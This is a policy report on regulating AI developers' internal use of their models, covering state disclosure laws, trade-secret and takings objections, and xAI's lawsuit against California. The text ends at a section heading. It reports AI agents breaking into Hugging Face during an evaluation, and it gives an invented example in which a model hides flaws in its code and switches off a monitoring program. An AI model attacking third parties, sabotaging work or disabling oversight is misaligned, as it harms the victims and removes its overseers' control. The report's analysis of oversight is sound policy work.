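# Objections to regulating AI developers' internal use of their models: trade secrets, security, research freedom and the law

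## Internal AI use, the duties that reach it, and the objections

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, use those models internally to write code, run experiments and help build the next model, often before any customer has access and sometimes with no plan to sell that version. Lawmakers long paid little attention to this use, and they based most AI rules on product law, where a company's duties start when it puts something on the market. California, New York and Illinois now have statutes that require the largest developers to tell a state agency about catastrophic risks from their internal use of AI. In November 2026, a panel advising California's governor proposed compulsory outside testing and limits on the use of AI to design AI.

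Software companies, their trade groups and the White House have resisted laws of this type. Opponents argue that oversight gives away trade secrets, makes models easier to steal, discourages research, and violates constitutional or administrative law. The strength of each argument depends a good deal on what the government demands.

### How internal use differs from release

Internal use is a developer's use of its own model inside the company, whether or not the public can also buy access to it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) uses a narrower definition, counting a system as internally deployed only when it is available exclusively within the organisation that built it. The paper distinguishes this from development, when staff are still building a tool that does no work yet. The wider definition fits the state laws better, because they refer to a developer's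 "internal use of its frontier models" and make no exception for models on sale. None of the three statutes defines the phrase.

The most obvious difference between internal use and release is timing. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect the most advanced systems to exist first inside the companies that build them, and think some may never be released. They reason that a system that can do the work of AI researchers helps the leading company extend its lead, and that this company may not want to sell its rivals the same help.

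The internal version of a model also tends to have fewer safeguards. A publicly sold model is trained to refuse harmful requests and has content filters and usage limits. Staff often work with what Kwon and Casper call "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, because refusals get in the way of research. An internal system also has wider permissions. It may read the company's private code, write experimental code, start training runs and call on other AI systems, none of which a customer's chatbot can do on the company's servers.

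Much of the work developers do with their models internally is AI research. Kwon and Casper cite OpenAI's goals of an automated research intern by September 2026 and a full automated researcher by March 2028. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that by its own measurements it had reached the first goal, with people still setting the research priorities.

### Why governments want to look inside

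When a model is released, users complain about it, journalists and academics test it, and competitors take it apart. Internal use produces almost none of this evidence, so a regulator learns of it only when the company chooses to disclose it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Scott Singer and others, 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the resulting difficulty as an evidence dilemma. If lawmakers act early, they may entrench a bad policy, but if they wait, the harm may come first. On that account, California's law is mainly meant to produce evidence.

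The example governments now have in mind is from July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for other developers. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the attack ran from 11 to 13 July, Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated and estimated that about 700 agents took part. California's attorney general has since sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

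The incident is good evidence that outsiders know too little about what happens inside these companies, but it is weaker support for periodic summaries. In a summary sent to a state office in the spring, OpenAI would probably not have predicted a failure that it took a week to trace.

### What the current rules require

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed that September, is the model for the state laws. New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* began as a different bill, but amendments in March 2026 brought its wording close to California's. Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) follows the same template and adds an audit. In the European Union, the AI Act sets the duties, and a voluntary Code of Practice explains how to meet them.

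In all three states, a "large frontier developer" is one that has trained a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

| Rule and status | Who must comply | Duties on internal use | How often | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Large frontier developers | Send a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use; publish a framework that covers how the company manages that risk | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets; yearly review of the framework | Summary: Office of Emergency Services staff with a specific need to know. Framework: the public, with redactions |
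| New York RAISE Act as amended, in force from 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developers whose models they develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York | Same summary and framework | Every three months, or on a schedule that the developer requests and the state accepts | Summary: an office in the Department of Financial Services, which may pass it to other government bodies. Framework: the public, with redactions |
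| Illinois SB 315, in force from 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Same summary; from 2028, the framework and an independent audit of compliance | Summary every three months or on another agreed schedule; audit every year | Summary: the state emergency management agency and attorney general. Audit report: the state and the public, with redactions |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice, duties in force since August 2025 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk that signed the Code | A high-level safety framework; serious-incident reports throughout a model's life; detailed model reports only for models on the market | New assessment after a material change in capabilities, as the provider judges it | The EU's AI Office |

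The EU row follows Kwon and Casper's analysis. The Illinois signing date, 6 July 2026, and start date come from Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The Illinois summary duty has no start date of its own, so it appears to begin with the Act in January 2027, a year before developers must publish the framework.

These duties are lighter than they first appear. In California the developer must send the state a summary of "any assessment" it has made, but the law does not directly order it to make one. The obligation is indirect, because the company must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and manages risk from internal use, and must then follow it or face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The public transparency report that accompanies a new model is required only when a company "deploys" the model, which the California Legislature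 defined as making it available to a third party. A model used only inside the company therefore does not require a report. An August 2025 draft provided for publication of the internal-use assessments, according to an outline by Stanford Law School (2025), but the enacted version sends them to the state in confidence.

Incident reporting has gaps as well. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California within 15 days, but three of the four kinds require death, injury or catastrophic harm (more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than a billion dollars in damage). The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Whether the Hugging Face break-in would qualify is arguable.

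The state laws may not last in their present form. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House, would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. In November 2026, one of its two sponsors proposed letting stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

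### Reporting, audit, inspection and prior approval

People who argue about "oversight" of internal use often mean different things by it. Four kinds of intervention need separating, because a good objection to one can be much weaker against another.

Under a reporting duty, the developer writes a document for the state and, within limits on false statements, chooses its wording and level of technical detail. The internal-use summaries are an example. Another would be a new duty to disclose how much computing power goes into automating AI development, which CalMatters lists among the November proposals. For secrets and security, whether a report goes to the public or only to an agency matters as much as whether the developer is subject to reporting or auditing.

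An auditor is an outsider who checks the company's records and practices against a standard. In Illinois the developer hires and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor may read unredacted material, while the state gets a redacted report. California has passed laws to credential and register AI auditors but does not yet require any developer to use one, according to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026). The November proposals would make verification compulsory and give regulators the unredacted findings (UA.News, *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*), which would bring the auditor's role closer to that of a state inspector.

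In an inspection, officials themselves choose what to examine, by visiting or by demanding records. Kwon and Casper cite US nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site with live access to monitoring data. They also describe a federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, under which regulators could request code, data and model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model). The bill's enforcement provisions would apply only once a company released the system.

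Prior approval makes an activity unlawful until the state permits it. Export licences work this way, and the Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, as it did in June 2026. *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (Random Lengths News, 2026) reports that the governor's proposals include a cap on AI systems designing their own successors. The cap could become a form of prior approval if developers had to ask before exceeding it. The proposed emergency shutdown power would stop only a use already under way, on compelling evidence of imminent catastrophe, so it isn't strictly prior approval. It is closer to approval than to the other kinds, though, because the state, not the developer, would decide whether the system runs.

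New York and Illinois also forbid large developers to operate without a current disclosure statement on file. This requirement is closer to registration than to approval, because the statement's listed contents are names, addresses, owners and contacts, with nothing about the safety of a model.

### The objections and who makes them

The fullest industry statement among the responses to California's law is an August 2025 letter opposing SB 53 as then drafted, from the Business Software Alliance (2025), a trade group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI. The group argued that outside auditors need confidential business information to do their job, and that the draft required them to send the state a summary without protecting any trade secrets in it. Google also cited the loss of trade secrets as an objection to broad disclosure rules in its 2025 submission to the White House. The strongest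 version of the argument applies beyond any one draft. A trade secret gives its owner an advantage only while it stays secret, and a method that took years to find may take a paragraph to describe. A report that explains why a model is dangerous may also have to explain what makes it capable, and if that explanation leaks, no later court order can restore the advantage.

The security objection starts from the same facts, but the worry is that a thief or hostile state could get hold of a model, or learn how to defeat its protections, and harm the public as well as the company. The trade group warned that published safety protocols could become a "roadmap for bad actors" and that an auditor with access to the system itself is a security risk. A state office holding reports from every large developer would also be a more attractive target than any single company's files.

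The research objection is more about uncertainty than paperwork. Researchers constantly change internal models and try things that may not work. If it is unclear when an experiment becomes a reportable use, the argument goes, cautious lawyers will advise against the experiment, or the work will move elsewhere. The Business Software Alliance said that the bill risked stifling frontier development in California while it continued in other places, and that short reporting deadlines would pull staff away from fixing the problem they were reporting. Critics who do not want weaker rules have also complained of vagueness. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), when New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025, she complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate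 specificity". Kwon and Casper, who want more oversight of internal use, object that the state laws require developers to review risks before using a model "extensively" inside the company but do not define the word.

California's legislators addressed several of these complaints. They dropped the audit, which the draft would have required from 2030. The trade group had worried that companies would have to file a report if an employee gained access to weights through a clerical error, but the enacted definition covers unauthorised access only if it results in death or injury. The letter did not specifically object to assessments of internal use, so it is weak evidence of what the industry thinks of the confidential summaries that California now collects.

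The constitutional objections come mostly from lawyers and litigants. They argue that a duty to write about catastrophic risk compels a company to speak on a contested subject, that forced disclosure of a secret may take property without compensation, that a demand for records may be an unreasonable search, and that one state may be regulating research done in another. The federal government has taken their side. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the creation of a Justice Department task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws, and both the department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's AI Act. Colorado replaced the act before any court ruled. In February 2026 the White House also opposed a frontier AI bill in Utah as "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill relied on published safety plans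 and incident reports and did not require prior approval of models, so the administration's opposition extends even to mild regulation.

The remaining objection is that an agency may lack the power it claims. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court ended federal courts' practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Court also requires clear authorisation from Congress for matters of great economic weight. These limits threaten a federal agency that stretches an old statute to cover AI laboratories far more than they threaten SB 53, whose duties the legislature wrote itself. Supporters of state regulation use the same argument. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement under which some state AI laws would give way to federal rules, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that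 the commission has no authority to override state law.

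## Which trade secrets a report on internal use could reveal

A report on internal use can harm a developer by disclosing information that the law protects as a trade secret, or by giving competitors a useful hint that no court would protect. Companies tend to base their arguments on trade secrets, though they tend to worry about the hints.

### The legal test, and how disclosure ends a secret

The federal definition of a trade secret, in the United States Code's *Definitions* (2021), covers almost any business, scientific or technical information that meets two conditions. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, and it must have economic value because others who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. The Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in the western states,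 splits the second condition so that jurors decide separately whether the information is secret and whether secrecy gives it value.

Most states have enacted a version of the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model law whose 1985 text sets nearly the same test. *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) also requires secrecy, commercial value that comes from the secrecy, and reasonable steps to keep the information secret. Under the directive, a particular combination of components can be secret even if people in the field know each component. Much of what goes into training a model is probably a combination of this kind.

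Two points in the drafters' comments on the Uniform Act matter for AI. First, the Act dropped an older rule that protected only information a business continuously used, so a company can also protect the results of long and expensive research showing that a process does not work. Second, information stops being a secret once the main people who could profit from it know it, as foundries might all know a way of casting metal, even if the public never learns it. Few companies train frontier models, so a leak to a handful of them could be enough to end a secret.

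Publication ends a secret immediately, and a competitor who reads about it in a published document has learned it by proper means. According to the comments, though, a company can share a secret with employees and licensees under restrictions and still keep it. By the same reasoning, a report to a state office that must keep it confidential should leave the secret intact until somebody leaks it. After a leak, a court can order a person who knowingly took the secret to stop using it, but the drafters wanted such orders to last only long enough to cancel the head start that person gained.

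The federal statute allows reverse engineering and independent derivation, and European Union law permits independent discovery and the study of products on the market. So if a rival learns from a public report only that something works, and then figures out how to do it independently, the developer loses part of its lead but normally has no legal claim.

### What a rival gains from each kind of secret

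The test can cover much more than source code. *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025) lists model architecture, training data, computing power, research ideas and knowledge of what does not work. Even the fact that a developer is pursuing or has reached a capability could qualify. These items differ greatly in value. The ranking below is a rough judgement, since no developer has published what it would lose from each disclosure.

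| What the developer knows | What a rival gains by learning it | Whether a risk summary needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A working copy of the model without the cost of training it | No |
| Training methods | A cheaper or better next model of its own | Only if the method itself creates a risk |
| Failed approaches | Time and computing power saved on dead ends | Rarely |
| Compute allocation | A view of where the developer expects progress, without the means to achieve it | In part, for computing spent on automating AI research |
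| The fact that a capability has been reached | More confidence that the goal is achievable | Yes |
| Safety test procedures | Usually little, unless the test is a cheap new way to measure ability | Yes, often in some detail |

Whether weights or training methods are the more valuable secret is debatable. Weights give a thief the whole model, but the model becomes outdated, while a good training method can improve several generations of a rival's own models. A written report is also far more likely to reveal a method than the weights. The bare fact that a model has some capability keeps its value for the shortest time, until the developer releases the model or publicizes the capability.

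Most of the information a regulator needs to judge risk is at the bottom of the table. This weakens the trade-secret objection as a general claim, but the objection still applies where the same sentence in a report would both help a regulator judge risk and reveal a trade secret.

### An invented summary, item by item

In this invented example, a developer uses an unreleased model, K, for AI research and sends a state office six pieces of information about it. Existing laws do not require these items. Kwon and Casper point out that the laws require summaries, without the underlying evaluation data, details of method or raw incident logs. But the published frameworks must cover the risk that a model gets around oversight, and that risk is hard to assess without roughly this information.

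| Item | Detailed wording | Vaguer wording |
|---|---|---|
| Existence and capability level | K finished training in March and completes software projects that take an engineer 40 hours, against 15 for our best released model. | We use an unreleased model that has crossed the second research threshold in our published framework. |
| Share of research work | K designs 35% of our experiments, mostly on choosing training data. | K designs between a quarter and a half of our experiments. |
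| Permissions | K can edit training code and start runs on up to 2,000 chips without approval. | K can edit the code that trains later models and start small runs without approval. |
| Test results | K hid a flaw in its code in 3 of 200 trials, after we retrained it on 500 examples of successful sabotage. | K hid a flaw in its code in 3 of 200 trials. |
| Incidents | While rewriting our memory-saving code for long documents, K switched off a monitoring program for six hours. | During an engineering task, K switched off a monitoring program for six hours. |
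| Safeguards | A small model trained on 50,000 labelled records scores every action, and staff review the top 1%. | A second model checks every action and staff review what it flags. It missed 4 of 100 planted violations. |

In the worst case for the developer, a competitor reads the whole report. It would learn from the first item how large the improvement is and roughly when a product might follow, and it could bring forward its own release. The vaguer version, which gives only the threshold, would still reveal that a better model exists. The regulator may find the threshold more useful, provided that the published framework ties each threshold to particular safeguards. However, the regulator would be less able to track the pace of improvement from quarter to quarter. Reporting broad bands of task length would restore some of that ability.

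A rival would learn little from the percentage in the second item, but much more from the remark about training data, because it shows where the developer finds its gains. A regulator doesn't need the remark unless K is also designing the safety experiments, which the regulator would want to know.

Permissions matter more to the regulator than almost anything else in the document because they limit how much damage K can do. A competitor could roughly estimate the budget for automated experiments from the chip count. Writing "small" instead would conceal that budget, but also the scale of the risk. A proportion would be a better compromise, such as runs using less than 1% of the company's computing power.

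Test results are the hard case, because the regulator cannot tell whether they are reassuring or worrying without knowing the test method. The meaning of three failures in 200 trials, for example, depends on whether the testers simply watched K work or first trained it to sabotage code. If a competitor learns the method, it gets an easy way to test its own models. The developer might reasonably resent that, but a rival that copies a good sabotage test is also less likely to cause a disaster, so the developer's commercial loss has a public benefit that the loss of a training method does not.

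A competitor would be interested in the incident report's mention of memory-saving code for long documents, which points to a product feature. The regulator would lose little if that mention were deleted, as long as the task had no bearing on why K switched off the monitor. The vaguer wording about the safeguards is more informative for an official because it gives the failure rate. The detailed wording describes a monitoring method that might save a rival some work. It might also help somebody evade the monitor, which is more a security problem than a commercial one.

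### When the risk and the advantage are the same fact

Careful drafting does not always protect a trade secret. Suppose K's abilities come from a new training method that also makes its written reasoning unreadable to people. The regulator needs to know that staff can no longer check what K is doing by reading its reasoning, but the cause is the training method, which is the developer's most valuable secret. Even if the developer reported only that the reasoning had become harder to read, without describing the method, competitors would learn what kind of method to look for.

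Hattingh, who generally wants more disclosure, accepts that it can conflict with protecting trade secrets. He imagines a developer with a novel and very efficient testing procedure that a competitor could reconstruct from its basic premise. The developer could lawfully black out the entire procedure in a public document, and the public would learn nothing about how the company tests for catastrophic risk. He adds that a general description may not convey how dangerous a model is, and that outsiders may sometimes need databases or weights, which are very likely core secrets.

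A single fact can also change a rival's decisions without teaching it any technique. Imagine a company considering a line of research that would cost $100 million and be worth $400 million if it worked. If the company puts the chance of success at 20%, the expected return is $80 million and it should drop the idea. Then it reads that a competitor has succeeded. If that raises its estimate to 50%, the expected return is $200 million, twice the cost, and the project goes ahead. (The numbers are invented, but the logic holds whenever doubt is what keeps a rival out.)

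It is unclear how often doubt has this effect in frontier AI. The leading companies already pursue automated research, so a report that a competitor had made progress towards it would shift their estimates less than a similar report about an idea that most of the field had written off. The argument is therefore strongest for surprising results and unfashionable methods.

### Abstract descriptions and what companies already publish

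The usual reply is that a summary as general as the vaguer wordings would rarely contain a trade secret. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, argues that specific instructions qualify as trade secrets far more easily than general descriptions, because a competitor can copy them directly. In his example, a developer that has invented a rule for filtering training data could disclose that it filters its data without revealing the rule. It could also keep secret how it divides data between the first stage of training, which gives a model its general knowledge, and the later stages that refine it.

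xAI's lawsuit against California has put this reply in front of a judge. The law at issue, AB 2013, has nothing to do with internal use. It requires developers of publicly available generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training data. According to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), the company claimed that its datasets were "valuable precisely because they are not public". In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. As PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) explains, xAI had described how datasets might matter to AI companies in general but had not alleged that its own were unique, unusually large or small, or cleaned in a distinctive way. Courts in the Ninth Circuit expect a company to identify its secret precisely enough to separate it from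 what the field already knows.

The day after it sued, xAI posted a short summary that it said revealed no trade secrets. It argued that full compliance would require it to disclose more. OpenAI and Anthropic both published summaries under the law.

xAI appealed, and at a hearing on 18 November 2026 the appeal judges seemed sceptical of its case, as Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reported. They had published no decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

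The ruling gives the reply only limited support. Bernal accepted that datasets could in principle be trade secrets, and xAI can still try to prove that its own are. A risk summary also needs specifics, most obviously the sabotage test, that a description of training data can leave out. But the ruling does support the narrower conclusion that a company cannot defeat a disclosure duty just by saying that its industry is competitive and its methods are confidential.

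The evidence is better on the second item of the invented summary, the share of research done by AI, because companies have voluntarily published such numbers. Kwon and Casper cite a statement by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI generated about 90% of the company's internal code. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic said that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's shared codebase in May. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. OpenAI has been less precise about shares but gave a figure for reliability. More than half of its agents' successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*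 (September 2026).

A company can hardly call such a figure secret after publishing it, and it would struggle to explain why disclosing the next quarter's figure would seriously harm it. The published percentages are not comparable, because some measure generated code and others merged code, and Anthropic used its own models to judge which work Claude led. A regulator would learn more from how a company counts than from a more precise percentage, and explaining the method would give a competitor almost no help.

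Voluntary publication is weaker evidence that the other items could be disclosed safely, because companies choose figures that impress customers and investors and choose when to publish them. Anthropic announced how much research Claude leads, but that does not show it could safely announce which experiments Claude runs.

### Why companies claim too much

When nobody checks a claim of secrecy, a company has good reason to make it too broadly, because it loses nothing by withholding harmless information but cannot take back a valuable disclosure. The legal test adds to the pressure. A company that is careless with a secret can lose legal protection for it, and a lawyer who lets a borderline item through may weaken a future lawsuit. Even an honest company would therefore black out more than it needs to. A company could also claim secrecy to hide embarrassing test results.

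Hattingh explains that the definition is so broad that a company can nearly always make some argument, and often only a court can say whether it is right. He found in September 2025 that frontier AI bills in four states required developers to justify their redactions but gave officials no procedure for contesting them. Other industries have claimed secrecy for the chemicals used in fracking, the ingredients of cigarettes, statistics on workforce diversity and the algorithms that inform criminal sentences. Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026), who support California in the xAI case, note in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* that industry has repeatedly attacked disclosure rules, including ones that made products safer, as a threat to trade secrets or market freedom. That history is a reason to check such claims, but it does not show that any particular one is false, and some of the formulas companies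 wanted to protect were no doubt valuable.

xAI's conduct fits the same pattern, but there is a more charitable reading. To prove that a secret exists, a company must describe it to someone, and a company that fears disclosure will want to say as little as possible. Courts can reduce the difficulty by accepting evidence under seal. A state office could do something similar by asking to see the detailed wording beside the vaguer one, though whether it has the power or the staff to do so varies by state.

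Overclaiming is also harder to spot in a confidential summary than in a public framework, where a redaction leaves a visible gap and usually a justification. A developer writing a summary can leave information out without marking the omission. If the fourth item in K's report said only that testing had raised no significant concerns, an official could not tell whether the company was protecting a clever test, was hiding a bad result, or had barely tested K.

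## When forced disclosure counts as taking property

A developer that can prove it owns a trade secret has a constitutional argument against disclosure as well as a commercial one. The Fifth Amendment, which binds the states as well as the federal government, forbids taking private property for public use without just compensation. The argument is that a trade secret is property, and that publication destroys it because its value depends on secrecy. A state that forces publication has therefore taken the property and must pay for it or stop.

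The Supreme Court accepted the premise in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). It has not heard another case about an alleged taking of a trade secret since then, although it still cites *Monsanto* with approval (Musser, 2026, *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*). It is harder to show that destroying a trade secret counts as a taking, because governments often reduce the value of property without owing the owner money.

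### Per se and regulatory takings

A court that finds a per se taking does not weigh the government's reasons. The government owes compensation if it seizes or occupies property, or if a regulation removes "all economically beneficial use" of it, which lawyers call a total wipeout. In other cases the owner has to argue that a regulation goes so far that it amounts to a taking, and the court weighs three factors from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. City of New York* (1978). In that case the city had refused to let the owner of Grand Central Terminal build an office tower above the station, and the Supreme Court found no taking. The factors are:

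- the economic damage to the owner;
- how far the rule upsets reasonable investment-backed expectations, meaning what the owner could fairly count on when it spent its money;
- the character of the government's action, which favours the owner when the action resembles an ordinary seizure and the government when it adjusts rights for a common benefit.

The choice between the tests affects what a court compares the loss of a trade secret with. Suppose publication destroys a training method worth $200 million to a hypothetical developer worth $200 billion. The loss is total if the court treats the method as the property, but only 0.1 per cent if it treats the whole business as the property. In *Penn Central* the Court looked at the whole site, not just the airspace above the station. Judges have not settled which comparison suits a company with hundreds of secrets.

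### Monsanto and the promise of secrecy

Monsanto, a chemical company, had to give the Environmental Protection Agency health, safety and environmental data to register its pesticides for sale. Congress changed the rules for this data in 1972 and again in 1978. Under the 1978 rules, the agency could use one company's data when considering a rival's application, and could release much of the safety data to the public. Monsanto sued, and the Court divided the data by when Monsanto had submitted it.

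| Date of submission | What the law then told the company | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | Nothing definite about how the agency could use or disclose the data | No taking |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | The company could mark data as a trade secret, and the agency had to keep it confidential | A taking, if the agency used or disclosed the data contrary to that promise and the company did not receive fair compensation |
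| After 30 September 1978 | The agency could use and disclose the data on stated terms | No taking |

Disclosure would have done the same kind of damage to data from all three periods, but what Monsanto could reasonably expect differed. After 1978 the company knew the terms and submitted its data in return for the right to sell its products. Before 1972 it had no promise to rely on, and the Court thought that a company in an industry under so much public concern and regulation should have foreseen that the government might one day decide to disclose such data.

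These results make it hard to read the case as a per se ruling. xAI argues for that reading in *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026), a Supreme Court filing on the side of drug makers. It says the justices in effect applied a per se rule, because they let one factor, the expectation of confidentiality, decide the matter. But if destroying a trade secret were always a taking, the date of submission would not have mattered. xAI replies that in 1984 the Court analysed every takings claim through *Penn Central*, which is a fair reason to think it might write the opinion differently now.

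The Court also declined to block the pesticide law. Congress had set up arbitration to decide what a rival should pay for relying on another company's data, and Monsanto had to go through arbitration first. If the payment fell short, Monsanto could sue the federal government for the rest.

### Philip Morris v. Reilly, where nobody had promised secrecy

A Massachusetts law required tobacco companies to report the ingredients of each brand, and allowed the state to publish the lists if it thought publication could reduce health risks. The state had not promised to keep the lists secret. In 2002 the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck the requirement down for taking trade secrets without compensation. According to Musser, no other court has invalidated an entire statute on that ground.

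The two judges in the majority gave different reasons. One applied the total wipeout rule, reasoning that publication destroys a trade secret completely. The other thought the rule covered only land, but found a taking under *Penn Central*. In his view, the companies had good reason to expect secrecy even without a specific promise, because they had guarded their recipes carefully and state law had long protected trade secrets in general.

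That is hard to reconcile with the result for Monsanto's pre-1972 data, which also lacked a specific promise. The best explanation is probably that Monsanto offered its data in exchange for a registration, while the tobacco companies were already selling their products and gained nothing new by handing over their recipes. Either way, the decision is a weak precedent because the two judges behind it could not agree on a reason, and it does not bind courts in California.

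The Ninth Circuit, whose rulings do bind federal courts there, has been less sympathetic to companies. Oregon makes drug manufacturers report information about their prices and may publish even trade secrets if it finds that the public interest requires disclosure, though it had never done so when the manufacturers sued. *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (Koh, 2025) reversed a judgment in the manufacturers' favour, with one judge dissenting in part. According to xAI, which criticises the ruling, the panel refused to apply the per se rule to intangible property and held that companies in a "highly regulated" industry lack a reasonable expectation that their secrets will stay secret.

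The manufacturers' trade association, PhRMA (2026), has asked the Supreme Court to decide whether regulation of an industry can defeat such expectations categorically. Moreno (2026) reported that the justices asked the federal government for its opinion on 22 June. xAI objects that pesticides and tobacco were heavily regulated too, and that companies in both industries won. The tobacco case supports that objection well, but the pesticide case supports it less, because Monsanto won only for the period covered by a promise, and heavy regulation counted against the company in the period before.

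### X.AI v. Bonta

Governor Newsom signed AB 2013, California's law on training-data summaries, in September 2024, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. A summary must cover at least 12 topics, including:

- the sources or owners of the datasets, and whether the developer bought or licensed them;
- the kinds of data and the number of data points, for which ranges are acceptable;
- whether the datasets contain copyrighted material or personal information;
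- how and why the developer cleaned or processed the data;
- when it collected the data and first used it, and whether it used synthetic data.

The law covers systems released as far back as January 2022 and has no exception for trade secrets. It has no enforcement provision, but LawAI, a legal research institute, expects the state to enforce it through a general law against unfair competition.

xAI sued the attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025. In xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC’s Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), which it filed on 16 January, the company asked the court to suspend the law during the case. It claimed both a per se taking and a regulatory taking, along with violations of free speech and due process. Its lawyers argued that a model is only as good as its training data, that developers therefore spend heavily to find sources their rivals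 lack, and that the summaries would give competitors a roadmap while telling consumers little that they care about.

Hattingh doubts both takings claims. To prove a per se taking, he argues, xAI must show that the law reaches the secrets themselves, not just that a summary offers clues to them. On the *Penn Central* factors, he finds the economic damage hard to assess from outside, and thinks the public has real uses for the information, such as spotting biases and checking whether a model was trained on the tests used to evaluate it. As for the company's expectations, he notes that xAI invested in a new industry whose rules were still forming, in a state that already requires disclosures about products from cleaning fluids to pesticides. He concedes that the public's interest is less obvious than it is with food ingredients, and that disclosure to a regulator might satisfy some of it.

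Judge Bernal did not need to settle most of this when he refused the injunction on 4 March 2026, because xAI had not shown that the law would expose any of its own secrets. *Trade Secrets 2026* (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, 2026) quotes his view that xAI's "generalized, abstract pleading" had prevented a ruling in its favour at that stage. He also rejected the free speech and vagueness claims as grounds for an injunction. The ruling does not decide what California would owe a company that proved the law would expose its secret.

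xAI appealed on 17 March, in case number 26-1591. Its lawyers told the Ninth Circuit that even a partial account of its data sources could show rivals what to collect, while California's replied that the company still had not identified a specific secret it would have to publish, according to Popular AI. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) lists five groups that planned to file friend-of-the-court briefs for California by 22 July. Among those that filed, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), with 28 scholars and civil society groups, and the Knight First Amendment Institute, whose position appears in Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), both concentrated on free speech. Their briefs offer the judges little help on takings.

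Atkins reported that the panel cited the circuit's recent decision on drug pricing at the November hearing. That is a bad sign for xAI's takings claim. While the appeal is pending, the duty to publish remains in force and Bernal has paused his own proceedings. Even a complete win for California at this stage would decide only whether xAI gets temporary relief.

### Reports that the state may not publish

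Unlike AB 2013, the duties on internal use keep developers' summaries confidential and let developers redact their public frameworks. No trade secret is destroyed unless somebody leaks it, so the takings objection is weak against all three state laws as they stand. It would become serious if a legislature required publication of the summaries or of unredacted audit findings.

A state could take a trade secret by using it, even if it never published it. Monsanto complained in part that the agency could rely on its data to approve a competitor's product, which saved the competitor the cost of the research. The equivalent in AI might be an agency that learned a new sabotage test from one developer's summary and then ordered every other developer to run it. The agency could avoid this by requiring a result, such as catching a given share of planted violations, and letting each company find its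 own method.

Compensation would also be easier to arrange for use than for publication. Musser recommends that AI laws include an arbitration procedure like the one for pesticides, because the Massachusetts law gave tobacco companies no way to claim payment and the court struck down the whole statute. In the pesticide scheme, though, an identifiable rival paid for the data it relied on. If a state published a training method, every competitor could benefit and none would owe anything, so taxpayers would have to cover the loss. The owner would have a strong incentive to claim that its method was worth billions, and an arbitrator would have little market evidence to dispute the figure.

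### Whether operating in a state is a benefit that can carry conditions

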